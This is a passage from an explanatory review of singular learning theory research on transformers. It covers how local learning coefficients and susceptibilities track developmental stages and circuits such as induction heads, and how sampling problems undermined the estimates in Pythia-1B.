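| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | falls | The shrinkage continues and spreads to earlier layers |

An induction circuit, which other researchers had already found in models of this design, develops during the third and fourth language stages. It continues patterns from earlier in a text. For example, if the name Dursley has appeared once, the circuit can complete it when its first token appears again. A previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time. The relevant first-layer heads attended more to the previous token during both stages, and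 the induction heads formed in the fourth. The language model's loss curve does not clearly show the stage boundaries, although the regression model's loss curve clearly shows two of its four.

The induction circuit is the most convincing match, because earlier work had established that it forms in such models and how to measure it. The other matches are weaker evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues chose the boundaries first and then looked for changes that coincided with them. A network changes in so many ways early in training that such a search might also succeed for boundaries placed elsewhere. Some structure also forms without a boundary of its own. For example, the heads of the induction circuit began to connect with each other during the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

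The stages were fairly repeatable. With five random seeds, every language model went through the first four stages and every regression model through all five. But *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports three more training runs of the same language model, and some of them had no third stage.

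Measures based on curvature are easier to tune, but they miss some of the boundaries. In the regression model, Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, detected the ends of the first and third stages but not the end of the second. Its agreement with λ̂ gives those two boundaries some independent support, because the trace is computed from second derivatives at a single point and λ̂ from first derivatives at many points nearby.

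The stages in which λ̂ falls are harder to explain. When both the loss and λ go down, the later solution has the lower free energy at every amount of data, so a Bayesian learner would never have preferred the earlier one. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theory of these stages an open problem. In the regression model, λ̂ probably falls because many weights in the final layers shrink to zero. The output then no longer depends on many of the other parameters, which should lower λ. They have no comparable explanation for the language model's third stage. They also have no theory of why the estimates stayed stable at checkpoints that were not minima, where a slope can push λ̂ below zero. A strong pull towards the checkpoint helped keep them stable.

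None of this shows that changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), dropped "drives" from the title and described the findings as "suggestive evidence" of a link.

### Refined coefficients and the multigram circuit

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part of it is changing, so Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs. A weight-refined LLC covers a single component, such as one attention head, and the sampler moves only that component's parameters. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different kind of data from the training data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two.

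Wang and colleagues used the same two-layer language model, which has 16 attention heads. They classified each head by the tokens it attends to and by ablation, which meant replacing the head's output with its average and seeing which predictions got worse. They found two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

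The 16 weight-refined LLC curves began alike and then diverged by head type. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched the classification. This is a modest test, since each layer has only eight heads and Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. The clusters also appeared in the three extra training runs, with a few heads in the wrong group.

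The final values fit the idea that the coefficient measures complexity. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have a higher λ̂, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as closing brackets or continuing a repeated pattern, had a lower one. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, that Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had found a similar result in experiments on grokking, where the coefficient correlated cleanly with the size of the task that a network had to memorise. Answering Skalse's objection requires this kind of evidence, which tests whether a low λ goes with simplicity in actual networks, but so far it comes from very small ones.

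Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have a higher λ̂ on code than on ordinary text, and heads that specialise in phrases rare in code to have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Ablation confirmed that this head matters more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. The curves on code also suggested that it formed several thousand steps later than the other, and a separate measure of how well the model used earlier text supported this.

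The multigram circuit was more surprising. A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that as heads began to work together, they would lose some of what they had learned before. To test this, they trained a one-layer model and used its predictions as the data for a refined LLC. This LLC reflected how much each head contributed to predicting the simple multigrams that a one-layer model can learn.

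During the third stage, this coefficient began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer while it was still rising for those in the second. A fall was easy to explain for heads that were turning into previous-token or induction heads, but the multigram heads in the first layer still seemed to be predicting multigrams at the end of training. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at what these heads were doing at different times. At step 8,500, one of them helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, it helped to close brackets instead, as did a head in the second layer.

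Next they tested whether the second-layer head depended on the first layer by removing the contribution of the first-layer multigram heads from that head's input only. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, starting at the point in training when they expected the heads to begin working together. The effect on simple brackets was small by the end of training. The weights also supported the dependence, because from the fourth stage on, the second-layer multigram heads read increasingly from the directions in which the first-layer multigram heads write.

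Hoogland told Filan that the coefficient gave the first hint that information about multigrams might be moving from the first layer to the second, and that ablations and similar analyses then verified the circuit. He also said that he and his colleagues still did not fully understand this model, and that he thought other techniques could cluster the heads too.

The comparison with ablation supports his view. Wang and colleagues found that one form of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC did. Ablation also usually takes less computation. The refined LLC was better at distinguishing the current-token head and one of the induction heads, while ablation showed more clearly that one multigram head had been unusual for much of training. For a finished model,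 the refined LLC therefore seems to add little to existing methods. It was more useful for following changes during training, where it pointed to a circuit that nobody had been looking for.

In Pythia-70M, a public language model with 70 million parameters, Wang and colleagues compared each head's coefficient on code with its coefficient on ordinary text. The difference between the two identified the previous-token head and all but one of the induction heads. Elliott and colleagues have since applied the idea of stages to reinforcement learning.

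### A test with and without a transition

In 2026 one researcher posted a test of whether the LLC follows the formation of structure. The test used the toy model of superposition with two hidden dimensions, where the expected event is easy to recognise. The effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how many dimensions the weights use, stays at about 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00.

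The researcher trained the model with 20 random seeds and otherwise identical settings. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, λ̂ was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the individual features had emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the rise in λ̂ coincided with the later jump.

The researcher then varied the sparsity of the data, meaning how often each feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features, one for each dimension, and never went through the transition. Yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much as at the usual sparsity of 0.7, when it should have stayed fairly steady if its changes came mainly from transitions. The researcher concluded that drift in the LLC mostly reflects the general course of training, and that the coefficient is useful only for confirming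 what other measures show.

This is one person's experiment on a toy model. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for plateaus rather than total drift, and a curve can rise a long way without a plateau. A network that keeps two features still has to learn them, so λ ought to rise even without a transition. The result still counts against using the size of a change in λ̂ as an alarm, since ordinary learning could set it off more easily than a transition could.

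The finding about seeds is a problem for the research agenda more than for the estimator. Three-quarters of the runs had no clean jump, even though researchers had the best evidence for transitions in this model. This result and the missing third stage in some of the language models mean that a stage found in one training run may not appear in the next. The test also doesn't measure how often plateaus appear in networks that go through no transition. To find out, someone would have to run the boundary-drawing procedure on such networks and count the boundaries it draws.

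## Language models: susceptibilities, compression and a known circuit

A refined LLC gives one number for one component on one kind of data. Finding out what the component does takes more numbers, ideally one for each token the model might have to predict. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained these numbers by adapting the idea of susceptibility from physics. Physicists apply a weak magnetic field to a material and measure how much its magnetisation changes, and the ratio of that change to the field strength is the material's susceptibility. Baker and colleagues instead change the data slightly and measure how each part of the network responds.

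### From one number to many

Suppose a small fraction h of the training data gives way to something else, such as computer code. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The localized posterior favours low loss, so it shifts a little, and averages over its samples shift too. For a component C, such as an attention head, the average to watch is that of φ, the rise in the original loss when only C's weights move. (Multiplied by nβ, this average is the component's refined LLC estimate.) The susceptibility is the rate at which the average changes with h, divided by nβ:

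χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0 = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance appears because the change in the data multiplies the weight of each sample by exp(−nβhΔL). Samples with a high ΔL lose weight, and if φ also tends to be high in those samples, its average falls. Researchers therefore need samples only from the original posterior and can reuse them for any number of changes to the data. The smallest possible change adds one token in one context. The susceptibility to this change is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that token.

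For example, consider the token that completes the second occurrence of "Dursley", and two attention heads, A and B. Suppose the sampler produces only two settings of each head's weights, and for both heads φ is 0.01 in the first and 0.03 in the second. When head A's weights vary, ℓ − L is 0.2 in the first setting and 0.6 in the second. In each setting, φ and ℓ − L deviate from their means in the same direction, by 0.01 and 0.2, so their covariance is 0.002 and χ is −0.002. When head B's weights vary, ℓ − L falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the covariance is −0.001 and χ is 0.001. The token's susceptibility vector is (−0.002, 0.001).

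Damaging head A hurts the prediction of this token more than it hurts the prediction of the average token, which suggests that A helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". They use "suppression" for the effect of head B, which seems to make the token less probable, since damaging B makes it more probable. Each head's values average to zero over the data, so their signs are relative to that head's average.

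### What the vectors recover

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads in which researchers had already found the induction circuit. They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads along which the tokens differ most.

The first combination accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads responded alike in this combination, which mainly separated tokens that start words from tokens that end them. The second combination accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. The same separation appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues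 trained from different random seeds, which suggests that this small signal is not noise.

The words "expression" and "suppression" have less support. The susceptibilities hardly correlated with how much ablating the head changed a token's loss. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adds new information, but it also means that ablation does not confirm their interpretation of the susceptibilities' signs. They found no simple relation between the susceptibilities and neurons that directly raise or lower the probability of particular tokens.

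In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same vectors through training. They mapped them with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep neighbours together. Early in training the map showed little order. By the end, tokens of different types lay in separate bands, and induction patterns had moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. A cluster of spaces and line breaks had also split off, which they attribute to a mechanism for counting spaces that earlier studies of this model had missed. The maps looked similar for all four seeds. Because UMAP can distort distances and densities, they also plotted the average susceptibility of each type of token, and these plots showed the main movements too.

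In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the public Pythia family, and to a much larger sample. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers, which gave 780,000 susceptibility vectors. After removing the response that all heads share, they linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and searched the resulting network for groups with many internal links and few external ones.

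They found 510 clusters. One contains words that begin sentences, another the endings of "I'm" and "I've", and another "thus" and "therefore". Some clusters separate different uses of the same token, so the vectors reflect more than which token comes next. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis, and the slashes in dates are separate from those in fractions and web addresses.

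Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by decomposing the data into patterns called modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons load on the same modes, so their susceptibility vectors should be close. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The researchers also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into a few active features at a time. Half of the clusters matched a feature. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so some mismatches are to be expected. The clusters also stayed coherent when the researchers measured the same tokens' susceptibilities in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both checks suggest that the clusters reflect patterns in text that many models learn, but neither tests whether the heads cause the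 predictions in the way the susceptibilities suggest.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* goes further by testing a prediction, though in a different kind of model. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities at the cells that had to be occupied for a path to exist implied that the model would learn the rule more easily from sparser grids. The researchers retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids, and it learned faster from the sparse ones. One might have guessed this without the measurement, since a sparse grid has fewer alternative paths.

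### Compression as an outside check

Nobody can calculate λ for a large transformer, so estimates of it have to be checked another way. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with how much compression Pythia models tolerate. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

Their main form of compression was quantization, which rounds every weight to a value on a grid. Rounding is harmless if the grid cell around the trained weights fits inside the basin. With d weights and a grid spacing of s, the cell's volume is proportional to s^d, and the volume of the basin is proportional to ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives a requirement of about

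(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight, so a model with a higher λ should need a finer grid. The argument is informal, since a cell can have less volume than a basin and still stick out of it.

Urdshals and colleagues looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Within each model, the number of intervals in that grid grew with λ̂, and the relation was nearly linear over selected ranges of checkpoints (R² of 0.98 or more). They also tried factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher λ̂ could mostly be factorized less before the loss rose too far, but the relation was looser, and for the largest model it flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also gave the expected trend, but adding equal noise to all weights gave no clear trend, perhaps because the weights change size during training.

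The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because both λ̂ and the number of intervals rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues obtained similar curves when they plotted the number of intervals against the training step, and many other quantities that grow during training would probably fit well too. A stronger test would control for training time, or compare models of the same size trained for equally long.

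The formula also cannot account for the number of bits. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, while the coarsest usable grid in the study takes two bits per weight. Most of the difference must come from terms that the formula leaves out. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relation more than it supports the equation.

Rounding the weights tests how much precision they need, which is close to what λ measures. The agreement between the rounding results and the λ estimates therefore gives some reassurance that the estimator works in models where no exact value is available. It does not resolve Skalse's objection, because a model can still work after coarse rounding without computing an intuitively simple function.

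### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

In 2026, Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first identified a circuit in Pythia-1B without using geometry, then checked whether geometric measurements agreed with it.

The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". A program can solve this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so Ji, Wang and Sun knew what the model ought to track at each position. With four types of bracket, Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86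 per cent of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Ji, Wang and Sun ablated these components, traced their effects and assigned 26 of them to a circuit. Some encode the current bracket, some update the stack, and some read which type of bracket needs closing. Later components convert that type into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. On new strings, removing the directions that represent the stack cut accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

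They then measured geometry at all 154 public checkpoints. Their first attempt used SGLD, which moved the weights much too far. In a check of five components and the full model at four checkpoints, the median displacement was 4.8 times the typical size of a weight. In the full model at the last checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.8, so the sampler was measuring a model that had lost nearly all its ability to predict closing brackets.

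The noise caused this. After s steps of size η, it alone spreads each weight by about √(ηs), which was 0.063 for a head, while typical weights were around 0.02. At each step, the loss gradient moved the weights about a hundred-thousandth as far as the noise did. The sampled loss was therefore high at every checkpoint, and the estimate for the whole model, λ̂, depended mostly on the checkpoint's own loss. Over all of training, λ̂ had a correlation of −0.99 with that loss, although a constant sampled loss explained much less of the variation in λ̂ after step 2,000.

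These settings used an unusually weak pull, so Ji, Wang and Sun repeated the check with the standard settings of the public LLC software. The weights still moved by three to seven times their typical size, and no chain stayed where the model's predictions were preserved. Nearly all the estimates were negative, because the gradient had fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings during sampling. Holding the weights in place took a pull of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength, the loss no longer influenced which weights the sampler visited (in Bayesian terms, the samples came from the prior alone).

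They tested plain SGLD, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used adaptive steps, short chains and a pull of 300. Under that pull, a weight that the loss does not constrain would eventually spread by 1/√300, or about 0.06, which is again more than twice the typical weight in Pythia-1B. The short chains may have ended before such weights spread that far.

### How much is curvature?

Ji, Wang and Sun kept the measurement local by drawing random displacements in proportion to the typical size of the weights and accepting only those that left the predictions almost unchanged. They replaced the loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, so the slope of the loss there is no longer a problem. They compared each estimate with the value given by the Fisher information alone, which treats the basin as a paraboloid.

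The average rise in divergence was almost identical to the paraboloid's, differing by 0.04 per cent for displacements of 2.5 per cent of the typical weight and by 0.65 per cent for displacements of 10 per cent. Effects beyond curvature accounted for about 0.03 per cent of the estimate itself at the highest ratio of nβ to γ at which they checked this.

Hoogland and van Wingerden objected that the Hessian misses the higher-order terms. In Pythia-1B, those terms contributed almost nothing at any scale where the predictions survived. The theorem about λ still holds, because it concerns the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but the experiment did not reach a scale at which λ differed measurably from a count of curved directions.

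Even that count depended on the curvature threshold, γ/nβ. Raising nβ lowers the threshold, so the count includes more directions. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ from 10,000 to a million, and faster beyond that. It would have levelled off if there were a clear gap between curved and flat directions. An LLC estimate for such a component is therefore a count at a chosen threshold, and values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same threshold.

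### Agreement with ablation

At the final checkpoint, Ji, Wang and Sun estimated the coefficient of each of the 144 components with a sampler that accepts or rejects each step. They compared this ranking with how much ablating each component changed the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. At these settings, λ̂ and the trace of the Fisher information ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997, so the trace, a simpler measure, would have worked just as well.

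The correlation between the estimates and the ablation effects fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, and it was slightly negative among the heads. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one. Ji, Wang and Sun took both the estimates and the ablation effects from the natural text, so their not having identified a circuit for it cannot explain the drop.

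The correlations also depended on how the noise was scaled. They rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text when every weight received the same absolute amount of noise, instead of an amount scaled to the typical weight. The true λ is the same in any coordinates, but an estimate made at a finite scale depends on them. A researcher who tried several scalings could make the agreement look much better or worse.

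Using geometry to monitor training depends on whether it changes at the same time as causal effect. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, after allowing for loss, weight size and training step. Most of this correlation came from trends shared across the whole model, since pairing each component's trace with the median ablation effect of all components still gave 0.50.

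The count of curved directions was more specific to each component, but it tracked the wrong components. Its changes correlated with ablation at 0.47 for components outside the circuit and at only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji, Wang and Sun explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. In their one-parameter example, a model predicts sθ with unit noise, and the right value of θ is 1. λ is 1/2 for every positive s because it counts the constraint regardless of its strength, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by s²/2, which can be tiny or enormous.

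A third quantity, which measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly, matched the ablation effect best. Changes in the two correlated at 0.97. This is unsurprising, since ablation scales the same output to zero.

Measuring components one at a time can also miss their joint effect. At step 32,000, ablating all eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating each head separately added up to only 0.08. During training, the sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects but not the joint effect. Ji, Wang and Sun list the study's limits as one model, one synthetic task, one batch of inputs and fixed coordinates. Pythia-1B also learned this task only partly and gradually, so the results may differ for a skill that forms abruptly.

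### Does the sampling problem reach susceptibilities?

Ji, Wang and Sun did not measure susceptibilities, so applying their results to susceptibilities requires inference. Susceptibilities are estimated with the same kind of sampling. Baker and colleagues name the quality of that sampling as their main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings "remains poorly understood". The covariance formula equals a response to new data only if the samples come from the localized posterior. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, the chain is closer to a random walk, and the covariance describes how random changes to a head's weights affect the loss on one token compared with the rest.

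Such a measurement could still be informative. The induction circuit appeared in all four small models, which would be hard to explain if the samples carried no information about the heads. Even in Pythia-1B, where SGLD sampling ruined the model's predictions, the estimates tended to rise as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, after allowing for loss, weight size and training step, but they did not track changes in that representation from one checkpoint to the next. The successes of susceptibilities therefore do not prove that the sampling was local. If it was not, the clusters could still be meaningful, but there would be less reason to interpret χ as the trained model's response to a small change in its data.

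Researchers could test this directly by recording how far the weights and predictions move in the chains they use for susceptibilities, then recomputing the vectors from samples that preserve the predictions. If the induction heads still separated and the clusters stayed together, the physical interpretation would be much better supported.
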